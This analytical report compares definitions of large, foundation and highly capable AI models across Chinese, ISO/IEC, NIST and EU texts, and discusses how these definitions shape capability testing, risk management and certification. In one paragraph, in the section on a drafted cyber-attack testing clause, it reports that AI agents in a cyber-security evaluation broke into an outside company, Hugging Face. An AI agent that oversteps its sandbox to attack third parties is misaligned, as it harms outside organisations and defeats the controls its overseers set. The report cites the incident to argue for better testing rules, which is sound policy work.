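GB/T 45288.1 is the first part of a planned five-part series on large-scale models. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards administration issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect the same day. In a draft English translation, SAMR's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) defines a large-scale model as a deep learning model that has learned from a large amount of data, has a complex computing architecture, can carry out complex tasks, and generalizes to some extent.

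None of the four conditions includes a number, but a note to the definition gives a parameter count of "generally not less than 100 million", depending on what the model does and what kind of data it handles. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, had about 117 million parameters, so this figure excludes very few of the language models that companies sell today. The introduction to the EU's AI Act uses a figure ten times higher, one billion parameters, as a sign of generality. Because the 100 million figure is in a note and is qualified by "generally", a model with 80 million parameters could still qualify.

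The same note states that, for large models whose training has converged, the logarithm of the number of parameters is proportional to the logarithm of the total amount of training data. If P is the number of parameters and D the amount of data, then log P = k log D, or P = Dᵏ. The note gives no value for k. If k were 0.85, a model trained on a trillion tokens would have about 16 billion parameters.

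The formula is at best a rough description of how developers choose sizes. It does not fit two of the models that the European Commission used as a guide for its compute criterion. Under the formula, the model with 3.8 billion parameters should have had more data than the one with 600 million, but it had less than a tenth as much. An assessor could not use the formula to decide whether a model is large.

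The conditions about tasks are less demanding than they look. The Chinese phrase for "complex tasks" does not distinguish singular from plural, so one complex task may be enough. In machine learning, generalization usually means doing well on examples that were not in the training data, and a model with only one use can do that. A fraud classifier with 200 million parameters, trained on billions of card payments, arguably meets all four conditions and counts as a large-scale model if it recognises fraud in new payments. The ISO/IEC draft, the AI Act and California's law all exclude a model that can only flag payments, however big it is.

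The standard's definition of "task" also doesn't fit its definition of a large-scale model. SAMR defines a task as the "training or inference object being scheduled", a unit of work that belongs to exactly one computing job. This entry, adapted from an older Chinese standard, suits the parts of the document about sharing computing resources. But substituting it into the definition of a large-scale model gives a model that can handle complex objects being scheduled, which can't be what the drafters meant. The 2022 ISO/IEC vocabulary avoids this problem because it defines tasks by their goals.

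### Forty-six tasks

Part 2 of the series, SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), covers testing and came out on the same day. It defines no terms and uses those in Part 1. The reference to Part 1 is undated, so any revision to those terms would also apply to Part 2.

The Chinese standard's most useful contribution to the question of generality is its list of typical tasks. Thirty of them test understanding, such as extracting information, reasoning about cause and effect, and recognising a speaker's voice, and 16 test generation, such as summarising, writing code and making video from text. Machine translation counts as one task, whatever the number of languages. The ISO/IEC draft requires a "wide range of tasks" but has no agreed way of counting them. The Chinese list would at least give assessors a common unit, though it explicitly covers only typical tasks and leaves out whole fields, including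 anything to do with proteins or weather.

The standard then sorts models by the data they handle. Three types handle one kind (text, images or audio) and four handle combinations. The standard divides the tests for each type into basic and enhanced. A text model has 12 basic tasks, including answering questions, translating and holding a conversation over several turns. The five enhanced tasks are understanding long texts, mathematical reasoning, understanding code, writing code and producing structured data. A model has to pass the basic tests before it takes the enhanced ones.

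This two-level division of tests is the closest the public Chinese texts come to a scale of capability, but it does not sort models into classes. The drafters divided the tests according to how widespread each ability is and what the industry's products are like. The standard requires at least 200 test items for each ability and averages the results of three runs, but it sets no pass mark, so testers decide what counts as passing. The division also does not identify the most capable models, since the leading models of 2026 can do all five enhanced tasks and many small models can do them passably.

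People score some of the answers from one to five on eight qualities, including harmfulness. A model gets five for harmfulness if it refuses every harmful question and gives no indirect help, and one if it fails to refuse most of them. Harmful answers include biased, violent or illegal content and content that conflicts with China's "core socialist values". The harmfulness score measures how a model responds to questions, so a very capable model and a weak one get the same score if both reliably refuse. The capable model would be far more dangerous if a thief copied the weights and trained the refusals away.

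Some of the tests touch on abilities that worry safety researchers. The code tests include finding and fixing problems in a program, and the question-answering tests include medicine and related biochemistry. But a high score counts only as a good result, and no score triggers a further check. This fits the purpose of the series, whose introduction explains that institutions had produced more than a hundred large models and rankings, and that users could not tell how good the products were. Part 3 defines levels of maturity, but they apply to the services that companies provide with large models.

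### Chinese safety requirements for services

China's safety requirements for generative AI are in a separate standard, GB/T 45654. The cybersecurity committee handled it, while the information technology committee proposed both the vocabulary and the large-model series. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), on basic security requirements for generative AI services, came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. It has one clause of requirements each for training data, models and safety measures.

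The standard applies to services that use generative AI to provide the public with text, images, audio, video or other content. The definition depends on who receives the output and has no minimum size, so it covers a small company's modest public chatbot but not a much more powerful model that a laboratory uses only for its own research. It also seems to exclude developers who publish weights without running a service. California's law takes nearly the opposite approach. It bases its definition on the training run and covers some internal use.

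The standard treats the model as something to check in its own right, which the European drafts for system providers hardly do. However, its appendix classifies risks by training data and generated content. In the introduction to its translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts whether the stricter measures can be enforced, because competition in China's AI industry is fierce and models are replaced quickly.

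The two committees also describe fine-tuning differently. In the large-model series, it means training a large model further on specialised data to make its predictions more accurate. In the cybersecurity standards, it is the stage after pre-training in which a generative model acquires abilities for serving particular fields, and a note adds that these abilities usually cover several fields. Neither description fits training a model to refuse dangerous requests well, because the aim of that training is neither accuracy nor knowledge of a field.

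### Definitions by Chinese associations and scholars

National definitions also spread through standards written by Chinese industry associations, which anyone may use. The Internet Society of China published *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求*, on large models for government work, on 18 July 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba's cloud company, Huawei and Baidu. It copies the definition of a large-scale model word for word from GB/T 45288.1, which SAMR had issued less than five months earlier. It cites the 2025 edition by date, so later revisions of GB/T 45288.1 would not change the definition.

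The association then defines a "government large model" as an AI model designed specially for government, with strong abilities in semantic analysis, information processing and prediction, and intended to improve decisions and public services. This definition classifies a model by its intended use, the opposite of the approach in the ISO/IEC draft and the AI Act. The same language model could therefore be a government large model in one city office and an ordinary large-scale model elsewhere. The definition also gives no measure of "strong" abilities, so it is unclear whether a model that performs poorly in government use would qualify.

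The association relies partly on the state for safety. Suppliers must support a choice of models that have been filed under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which govern services offered to the public. This administrative filing, rather than the definition, determines which models are acceptable.

A guide to testing language models for banks in the Chengdu–Chongqing region, *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (2025), cites SAMR's testing standard but has its own definition of a large language model, which requires training on a large amount of text and the ability to understand text, generate it and handle many language tasks. The definition does not mention parameters, whereas the ISO/IEC draft requires a large number of them.

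The term "general-purpose" is also used in China. The Internet Society of China's compliance management guide, *人工智能通用大模型合规管理体系 指南* (2025), came out on the same day as the Chinese government standard. Its Chinese title uses "general-purpose large model" (通用大模型), which the association's English title translates as "general-purpose foundational model", so the drafters treated "large" and "foundational" as near equivalents. The two terms differ under the national definition if one complex task is enough to make a model large.

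Legal scholars separate the ideas more clearly. *人工智能通用大模型市场竞争治理架构探设* (陈 and 董, 2025), a competition law article from Nankai University, describes large models as having billions or even trillions of parameters and divides them into general-purpose, industry and more narrowly specialised models. A general-purpose model provides the most basic AI capabilities and works as a base in many fields. This definition is much closer to the ISO/IEC idea of a foundation model than the national standard is, although it has no official status.

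### American guidance

NIST staff write its guidance and usually invite public comments on a draft. NIST is not a consensus standards body, and national members do not vote on its publications. Private companies can ignore the guidance.

NIST's online glossary defines an *artificial intelligence system* as any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that operates wholly or partly using AI. This is far broader than the ISO/IEC definition, which requires an engineered system that produces outputs for human objectives. Under NIST's definition, a hospital's whole records system would be an AI system if one feature used AI to suggest appointment times. The definition also blurs the distinction between models and systems, since a model stored on a disk could be software that "operates" using AI once somebody runs it.

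The glossary takes the definition from SP 800-218A, NIST's 2024 guidance on secure software development for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". President Biden's 2023 executive order had asked for this guidance, and the AI system definition uses the order's wording. When Trump revoked the order, the definition remained in SP 800-218A and the glossary because both had copied it.

The order's minimum parameter count for a "dual-use foundation model" was at least a hundred times the figure in the Chinese note on large-scale models. The order also required ability at dangerous tasks, so its category is the only one of these that depends on what harm a model could do. To apply the definition properly, an assessor would have to test for dangerous abilities, which takes expertise and sometimes secret information. That is probably why the government's reporting rule relied on training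 compute.

### National copies of the ISO/IEC vocabulary

Other countries have mostly adopted the international ISO/IEC text. Japan's edition, JSA's *情報技術－人工知能－人工知能の概念及び用語*, dates from 21 August 2023. The Information Processing Society of Japan prepared the draft, and a committee of the Japanese Standards Association reviewed it. Japanese law requires a review within five years, so Japan has to decide by August 2028 whether to keep, revise or withdraw the standard. Canada's CSA Group also adopted the ISO/IEC text in 2023, and South Korea followed that December.

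These countries adopted the 2022 edition, so their standards also lack a term for foundation models. Each country's standards body will have to adopt the generative AI amendment separately. For some time after ISO publishes it, a Japanese and a German company could therefore be using vocabularies with the same standard number but different contents.

### Size, breadth and harm

These texts, together with those from earlier in the story, choose quite different properties to define their objects by:

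| Text | Date and status | Term | What decides | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, GB/T 45288.1 | February 2025, recommended national standard | Large-scale model | Data, architecture, complex tasks, generalization | Generally at least 100 million parameters, in a note |
| China, GB/T 45654 | In force since November 2025, recommended national standard | Generative AI service | Providing generated content to the public | None |
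| Internet Society of China | July 2025, association standard | Government large model | Design for government use | None |
| NIST, SP 800-218A | 2024, guidance | AI system | Any use of AI | None |
| US executive order | 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Dual-use foundation model | Ability at dangerous tasks, breadth and size | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| ISO/IEC draft amendment | 2025, enquiry draft | Foundation model | Range of tasks | None |

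ETSI's security standard of January 2026 uses yet another property, the technique, because it applies to AI based on deep neural networks.

The number of parameters is a practical measure because the developer knows it exactly, outsiders can count it if the weights are public, and it does not change when people find new uses for the model. But it is a poor guide to ability. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and models with a few billion now do better on many language tests, partly because developers train them on more and better data. A threshold high enough to exclude today's small models would therefore exclude some that are more capable than GPT-3.

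Breadth follows ability more closely, and judging by SAMR's list, it can probably be tested fairly routinely. Breadth still would not separate a competent small chatbot from a leading one, since both can attempt nearly all 17 text tasks. Their scores would differ, but none of the definitions uses scores. Potential for harm does separate them, but tests for it are hard to run and publish, and they go out of date quickly. China's and SC 42's drafters may have avoided this criterion for those reasons, or because they were trying to describe products rather than dangers.

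### Did national positions shape the ISO wording?

No public source shows that SC 42's experts borrowed from the Chinese definition. They could have read it, since it came out in February 2025, six months before voting on the ISO/IEC draft opened. The two texts share the phrase "large amount of data", and the draft's entry for a large language model, like the Chinese note, mentions the number of parameters. But almost everyone, including the European legislators, describes such models this way, so the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing. The draft includes none of the more distinctive Chinese features, such as the minimum of 100 million parameters or the relation between size and data.

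China has been trying to play a larger part in international standards. The government's 2024 guide to AI industry standards, translated by CSET, set a target of taking part in more than 20 international standards by 2026. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告(2025 年)* (2026), a yearly report from a Chinese government research institute, describes global competition over AI standards as intensifying. Neither document mentions the wording of ISO/IEC 22989, and taking part in a standard does not necessarily change its definitions.

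The comments that national bodies submitted with their votes on the draft would be better evidence, but they are not public. China might have asked for a size threshold, the United States for a harm-based category, or some country for both, and outsiders would find out only if the final text changed. The influence that can be traced is from the ISO/IEC vocabulary to China's entries for machine learning and neural networks and to the Japanese, Canadian and Korean editions.

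## How does a missing category limit what later standards can require?

A requirement in a standard needs something to apply to and someone to carry it out. If the vocabulary has no term for the thing being regulated, drafters have to use the nearest existing term, which usually covers too much or too little. A committee may write requirements for the most capable models, but the existing terms do not separate those models from the rest.

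### From scope clause to audit

A standard for the most capable AI models needs a term for them in its scope clause. The 2022 vocabulary includes "AI system" and "machine learning model", but both terms also cover spam filters. The generative AI amendment would add "foundation model".

Under the substitution rule, a definition can replace its term in any sentence, so a standard covers everything that fits the definition of the term its committee picks, regardless of what the committee intended. If the committee picks "foundation model", the standard covers protein models and small language models that run on laptops as well as the models behind the leading chatbots.

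ISO and IEC use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and the subject of a "shall" is normally an organisation or one of the vocabulary's roles. If the vocabulary lacks the right category, the committee has to write the duty for a related category. A duty meant for the firm that trained a model then falls on the firms that sell systems built on it.

A category that is too wide causes a different problem, because a committee may weaken a requirement to suit the smallest developers. For example, a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model can easily afford a test that takes ten security specialists a month, but a university group with a small language model cannot. The group's national standards body would probably object, and a committee that works by consensus might then change "shall" to "should" or add "where appropriate", so the largest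 developers could skip the test too.

Finally, an auditor checks whether a company conforms, usually by examining a sample of the activities and parts of the company within the audit's scope. If the standard has no category for highly capable models, the company has no reason to list its own separately, and the auditor may never come across them. An auditor who does notice one can report a failure only against a requirement, so a concern about the model's abilities would be at most a remark in the report.

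### A drafted requirement

Suppose SC 42 wanted developers to check whether their models can break into computers, and wrote this hypothetical clause using the terms in the generative AI amendment:

> The AI developer shall test each foundation model for cyber-attack capability before using it internally, and shall repeat the test when the model's capability rises above the set level.

With the ISO/IEC definitions in place of the terms, slightly shortened, it becomes:

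> An organisation that develops products or services using AI systems shall test the cyber-attack capability of each logical representation of something that is used in an engineered system with human-defined objectives and that people can use for, or readily adapt to, a wide range of actions required to achieve specific goals. It shall run the test before using the representation internally and again when the representation's capability level rises above the set level.

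The end of the clause has hardly changed, because the vocabulary has no definitions to put there. The entries in ISO/IEC's 2022 text and the ISO/IEC draft supply the following:

| Words in the clause | What the vocabulary supplies | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | A role in clause 5.19, as a kind of AI producer | Whether a company with a model but no product has this role |
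| Foundation model | A draft entry | How many tasks make a wide range, and whether an unused model counts |
| Test | An entry for test data, for assessing "a final model" | Whether to test a model that is still in training |
| Cyber-attack capability | Only "performance", a "measurable result" | Which attacks to test, with what tools and how many attempts |
| Using it internally | Life cycle stages such as deployment and operation | Which activities inside the company count as use |
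| Capability level, set level | Nothing | The scale, the level and who sets it |

The developer's role is the easiest problem to fix. A laboratory that has trained a general model but built nothing with it fits the roles in clause 5.19 poorly, but most laboratories have other products and would count as developers anyway.

Timing is a more awkward problem under the strict reading of "used in an AI system", because a model may become a foundation model only when staff first run it. The developer would have to finish the test before then, while the clause did not yet apply to the model. The looser reading avoids this problem.

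Capability is harder to define. Performance is the result a tester happened to get, while capability is what the model can do under favourable conditions, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose a test has 40 hacking exercises and the set level is ten solved. One tester types each exercise into a chat window once, and the model solves two. Another gives the same model a command line, security tools and 20 attempts at each exercise, and it solves 15. Both results are measurable, but only the second tester would report that the model had passed the set level.

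The second half of the clause is also circular. The developer has to repeat the test when the model's capability passes the set level, but only a test can show that it has. A practical clause would need a trigger that the developer can observe without testing, such as further training, new tools or a date. New tools can improve what a model achieves without any change to the model itself.

A developer could date the start of "using it internally" to any of several points. Researchers may chat with a model while it is still in training, engineers may let it write code a few weeks later, and eventually the whole company may have access to it. Running the cyber-attack test is arguably a use as well, and if so, nobody can obey the clause, because the developer would have to test the model before testing it.

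Tests can do damage, even though a drafter would probably exempt them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that in July 2026 agents in an OpenAI cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A duty that began when a company sold or deployed a system would have begun too late, because the harm came from models under evaluation rather than a marketed product. An exemption for testing would therefore need conditions, for example on how well the developer isolates the model from outside networks, and those conditions would need their own definitions.

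This leaves an auditor with little to enforce. One developer might decide that internal use begins when all its staff get access, test the model in a chat window and set the level at the skill of a professional attacker. Another might test partly trained models with full tools and set the level much lower. Both could show that they meet the clause if they kept good records, even though researchers at the first company may have used an untested model for months.

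The clause would also apply to a protein model that a university releases for biologists. That model cannot hack anything, but the university would still have to run the test or argue that the clause was not meant to cover it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 attaches risk to

The published standards avoid some of these problems because they don't require such a test. ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems, covers the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces its text unchanged. Europe has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, and Slovenia's edition is dated 2026.

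The scope clause covers organisations that provide or use "products or services that utilize AI systems". This clearly includes a laboratory that sells a chatbot. A laboratory that only trains models for its own research might still count as a user of AI systems, though the wording fits it less well.

ISO/IEC 42001 cites the 2022 vocabulary by date in its list of normative references, so the generative AI amendment will probably not affect it. Its clause on definitions omits the date, which could mean that the amendment does apply. Even then, the amendment would change little, because the standard has no requirements specifically for foundation models.

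Under clause 6.1.1, the organisation determines its risks from an AI system's domain and application context, its intended use, and the organisation's own circumstances. The clause does not list the system's abilities. A general model in a research laboratory has no particular domain yet, and its intended use may be "research". If the laboratory considers only the listed factors, it may estimate a low risk for a model with dangerous abilities.

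The next steps depend heavily on the organisation's own choices. It sets its AI objectives and its criteria for acceptable risk. It then has to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives" and assess the consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies if they occurred. The assessment therefore covers harm to outsiders, but only from risks the organisation has already identified. Its management approves the plan for dealing with the risks and accepts any remaining risk.

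The standard then lists 38 controls in an annex, on subjects from data quality to suppliers. An organisation compares its own measures with the list and can leave out a control if it justifies the decision in a "statement of applicability". One control is to define how to verify and validate an AI system, and another is to meet the appropriate requirements before deployment. A developer could choose to include a cyber-attack test under either, but might not regard research use as deployment and so might not apply the second control to it.

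Another annex describes seven possible sources of risk:

- the complexity of the environment
- lack of transparency and explainability
- the level of automation
- problems with machine learning, such as poor data
- hardware faults
- flaws in the system life cycle
- the maturity of the technology

Capability is missing from the annex too, though the annex does not claim to be complete. The security guidance similarly presents AI mainly as a target or a defender. It warns of attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or tampering with its training data, and mentions using AI to detect attacks.

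### The case that ISO/IEC 42001 is wide enough

A defender of the standard can point to clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment. It requires the organisation to define a process for assessing the potential consequences for people and societies of "the development, provision or use of AI systems", which includes work done before any sale. The assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse, and by 2026 a developer could hardly call the use of a language model for hacking unforeseeable. The guidance suggests evaluating a system's components as well as the whole, which would include the model.

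This argument is serious enough that an auditor could use it to ask a developer difficult questions, but it leads to a written assessment and not necessarily to a test. A company could record that its model might help attackers, judge the danger small because only staff have access, and accept the remaining risk. It would then meet the clause's requirements without finding out how good the model is at breaking into computers.

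The organisation must also repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever "significant changes" are proposed or occur. Replacing a model with a much more capable one seems significant, but the standard doesn't define the word. The guidance's examples of reasons for an impact assessment include changes in a system's purpose, the complexity of its technology, its level of automation and the sensitivity of its data, but not an increase in its capability.

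The two kinds of assessment also differ slightly in what triggers them. The rule for impact assessments mentions only proposed changes. If a model turns out to have an ability that nobody planned, the change has occurred without being proposed. Read strictly, the rules would then call for a new risk assessment but not a new impact assessment until the next planned date.

A company can make ISO/IEC 42001 stricter for itself, because its internal audits must check its own requirements as well as the standard's. If a developer wrote the drafted clause into its management system, with its own definitions of capability and internal use, the audits would have to cover it. The company must also identify the relevant requirements of interested parties, who could include a regulator. Its management system can therefore include a rule about capability that the standard itself doesn't contain.

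The missing category is probably not the main reason SC 42 left capability out of ISO/IEC 42001. The standard shares its structure and much of its wording with ISO's other management system standards, which set few technical limits. ISO 9001, on quality management, does not define a good product. Even with a term for highly capable models, SC 42 might have kept the requirements general. The vocabulary matters more for a later standard with specific requirements.

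### ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk of a project

ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, came out in February 2023, and CEN approved it for Europe a year later. It contains recommendations, not requirements, so an auditor could not fail a company for ignoring them. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it takes its terms from the 2022 vocabulary, which it cites by date throughout.

Under the guidance, organisations should pay particular attention to risk "at the AI system project level", keep an inventory of where they develop or use AI systems, and consider the objectives and purpose of those systems. A hospital with four diagnostic programs would have four clear entries in its inventory. A developer with one large model could enter each product built on the model and assess the same underlying ability repeatedly, or treat the training of the model as its own project. The second option makes more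 sense, but the guidance connects a project to the life cycle of an AI system, and a system may not exist yet when the model is being trained.

In some respects the guidance suits the most capable models better than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It recommends considering the internal use of AI systems, a phrase close to the one in the drafted clause, but does not define the phrase. It also advises developers to track further uses of their systems and watch for emerging risks and new research findings. A developer who followed this advice would soon come across the evidence that models can hack.

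The ISO/IEC guidance uses "capabilities" in two senses. In a table on an organisation's internal circumstances, the word means the organisation's resources and knowledge, such as money, time and people. Elsewhere in the same table, the guidance advises organisations to educate stakeholders on the "capabilities, failure modes and failure management of AI systems", where the word must mean what the systems can do. A company assessing its capabilities would therefore count its engineers or test its models, depending on the sense. A vocabulary entry could have distinguished the two.

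### What a certificate covers

An organisation that meets ISO/IEC 42001 can ask an outside body to certify it. The certificate covers only what falls inside a boundary that the organisation draws and must document. If the organisation is part of a larger entity, the word "organization" in the standard refers only to the part inside the boundary, and "top management" means the people who run that part. A company could therefore seek certification for the department that runs its chatbot and leave out the one that trains its models.

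Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it was one of the first frontier AI laboratories with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Anthropic described the certificate, issued by the accredited certification body Schellman Compliance, as independent validation of its framework to "identify, assess and mitigate potential risks associated with our AI systems". An Anthropic help page also lists the certification for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. Neither page gives the boundary of the certification, but customers can look for it in the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its online trust portal.

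The announcement also mentions that the certification builds on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework for handling the risks of increasingly capable models. This policy is not part of the standard. If Anthropic had made it part of its management system, an auditor might well have looked at how the company followed it, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show that this happened.

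Microsoft (2025) named two products covered by its certificate, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat, which ran largely on OpenAI models at the time. The certificate was evidence of how Microsoft managed these products and dealt with suppliers, but not of how OpenAI had trained or tested its models.

OpenAI also reports its audit coverage by product. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products and three audit programmes, which concern security and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the three, though OpenAI may still hold that certificate. A table organised by product leaves out any model that the company uses only in-house.

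A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 gives a customer stronger evidence than a company's own assurance. It shows that, at the time of the audit, the organisation had a policy, people responsible for AI, a method for assessing risks and impacts, and records that satisfied an independent auditor. But it does not show whether the developer's most capable model was within the certified scope, whether anyone tested that model for dangerous abilities, or what any such test found.

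A certificate can also become outdated, because certification bodies usually issue it for three years, and a developer may release several generations of increasingly capable models in that time. The certification body checks the organisation every year in between. These checks can reveal a failure to repeat an assessment, but they concern the management system, and the certificate stays the same.

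### Should a vocabulary stay neutral about risk?

Some people would argue that a vocabulary should describe things and leave other standards and governments to decide which of them are dangerous. There are good reasons for this. The vocabulary serves every sector, from farming to defence, and a model that worries a bank may be harmless in a museum. A label such as "high-risk model" would also decide the result of a risk assessment before anyone carried it out. ISO/IEC 23894 notes that some standards define "risk" to include good outcomes as well as bad ones, while others include only bad ones. A vocabulary that adopted one of these meanings could add to the confusion.

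Neutral terms are also easier to agree on. National bodies disagree about how dangerous AI is, so a definition that assumed a particular level of danger could delay the whole vocabulary, including dozens of undisputed entries.

Capability is distinct from risk, so a standard could define it without classifying any capability as dangerous. Chemists define the flash point of a liquid as the lowest temperature at which its vapour can catch fire near a flame. The definition doesn't include storage rules or classify the liquid as dangerous, but transport rules use the flash point to decide which liquids need special containers. Similarly, an entry for capability could cover what a model can achieve on a given kind of task under stated conditions, including the tools and the number of attempts. The entry would apply to both translation and hacking, without judging either.

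The vocabulary already has terms for properties that matter to safety, such as robustness, controllability and autonomy, and the draft amendment also describes safety alignment. It would be odd to call these terms neutral but a term for capability biased.

The objection is right on two points. A committee that defined only cyber-attack capability would reveal its concerns, so a neutral entry would have to define capability in general and leave the choice of tasks to later standards. Experts also disagree on how to measure capability, so SC 42 could reasonably hesitate to define it. But SC 42 defined performance despite the same problem, and an entry for capability that stated its conditions would be more precise than the one for performance.

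With such an entry, the drafted clause would require both the tester with the chat window and the one with the security tools to state their test conditions, so an auditor could see why their results differed. The entry would not decide which conditions a developer has to use, when internal use begins or what the set level should be.

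## Can a later standard supply the missing definition itself?

Yes, the ISO and IEC drafting rules let a committee define terms in its own standard or take them from a law, as JTC 21 did when it copied eight terms from the AI Act into its quality management draft. A committee that wanted the cyber-attack testing clause could write its own definitions of "capability level" and "internal use" without waiting for SC 42 to add them to the vocabulary. If local definitions work well, the gap in the vocabulary can't be the main reason why published standards require so little of the developers of the most capable models.

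### How functional safety got its levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system working when it should, such as a sensor and valve that release pressure from a chemical tank. The general standard on the subject, IEC 61508, has a separate part for definitions, first published as IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998). That part defines "safety integrity level" (SIL), which the other parts use to set stricter requirements where protection matters more.

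The OPC Foundation, an industry body that writes communication standards for factory equipment, reuses IEC's definition of a safety integrity level (SIL). There are four levels, with 4 the highest, and two tables in Part 1 of IEC 61508 give a range of values for each. If a plant rarely needs a protective function, SIL 1 allows the function to fail between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times as strict, so SIL 4 allows between one failure in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

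Engineers set a level through hazard analysis, which *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide, describes as the step that determines whether a hazard needs a protective function at all. If it does, they specify what the function must do and how reliably. Suppose dangerous pressure builds up in the tank about once every ten years, and the company accepts an explosion at most once in 20,000 years. The valve would be needed about 2,000 times in that period, so it may fail at most once in 2,000 times, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the range for SIL 3. The company then has to follow stricter design rules and use a more independent assessor than it would for SIL 1.

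IEC did all this without a general vocabulary to draw on, and its definitions then spread to other standards. IEC (2010) classes the first four parts of IEC 61508 as basic safety publications, which other committees are meant to use when they write their own standards. The cover of the draft third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists more than 20 other committees and groups with an interest in the draft.

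Unlike a capability level, though, a SIL belongs to a safety function in a particular installation. According to a note to the definition, it is "not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". The same type of valve could therefore serve a SIL 1 function at one plant and a SIL 3 function at another. The analysis behind a SIL starts from a known use, which a general-purpose model does not have. The danger with a safety function is also that it fails, whereas a model that can break into computers is most dangerous when it works well.

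IEC's drafters also had a quantity to grade, the chance of failure, which engineers could estimate from records of valves and sensors. Software's chance of failure is much harder to measure, so for software they matched each level with recommended development techniques. A standard can therefore set graded duties without measuring everything directly, but the four levels still get their meaning from numbers that plants everywhere share.

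### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the voluntary Code of Practice, is a closer comparison because it is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and does not cover AI systems. The independent experts who led the drafting said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had only about 5 to 15 providers in mind.

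The chapter relies mainly on systemic risk tiers, which are levels of capability at which a company will treat a model differently. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies define their own tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. At least one tier for each risk must be above the model's current level, so the company has to decide what it would find unacceptable before it has a finished model it wants to sell.

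Suppose a company uses the 40 hacking exercises from the previous section, with full tools, and says a model reaches its cyber tier by solving ten. To allow for error, it decides to act at eight. If a model solves six, it is below the tier and the company can accept the risk. If the next version solves nine, the company has to treat the tier as reached.

Reaching a tier does not automatically stop a release. Example text from METR describes an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". The company could train the model to refuse hacking requests, limit who has access and protect the weights against theft. It would then test these measures and reassess the risk. Commitment 4 in the *Code of Practice Explorer*, an online edition of the code by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ties the decision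 whether to proceed to this assessment. The decision covers development and use as well as sale, so it applies to models still inside the company.

Other commitments require the company to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, its risks and its safeguards before placing the model on the market, and to report serious incidents. The chapter thus sets duties similar to those in the drafted cyber-attack clause without needing an ISO/IEC term.

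They did need a term from the AI Act, because "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" determines who the chapter is for. The chairs warned that the compute threshold behind that category may soon stop working well. A committee that borrows a legal term depends on legislators to keep it up to date. SC 42 would also have to persuade American and Chinese national bodies to accept an EU term.

The chapter also leaves the content of the tiers to the companies. METR (2025) offers a template, with placeholders, for the documents that signatories have to write. In November 2025 it added tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation, and said it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Two signatories can set their cyber tiers at quite different levels, and the AI Office will have to judge whether both are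 good enough.

Commitment 6 of the chapter, on protecting models against theft, compares models directly. It exempts a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. But the commitment by itself does not settle whether a model counts as inferior if it is worse than the downloadable one at hacking and better at biology.

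### What SC 42's newer projects define

SC 42 has several projects that could have filled the gap themselves. The table covers what is public about the terms in each.

| Project | Subject | Model-level terms of its own | Latest public stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Yes, "AI model" | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming of AI systems | Plans its own terms, but for red teaming | Approved project, August 2026 |
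| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of text-to-text generative AI systems | Proposal takes them from the vocabulary and its amendment | Approved project, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25568 | Risks of generative AI systems | None in the 2024 outline | Proposal vote closed January 2025, and the project went ahead |
| ISO/IEC 25590 | Output quality of generative AI applications | Not public | Committee draft |
| ISO/IEC 25623 | Describing machine learning models | Not public | Registered April 2025 |
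| ISO/IEC 26200 | Evaluating large language models | Not public | Preliminary item, January 2026 |

The published specification, ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge". A note adds that both a machine learning model and an expert's rules in an older kind of AI program qualify. Most nearby entries give a source. The final draft shows that the drafters took "AI system" from the 2022 vocabulary and "classification model" from ISO/IEC 23053. The 2022 vocabulary had no entry for "AI model", so they wrote one. The new definition does not mention range of tasks or capability, but it does show that a committee can define a term missing from an earlier vocabulary.

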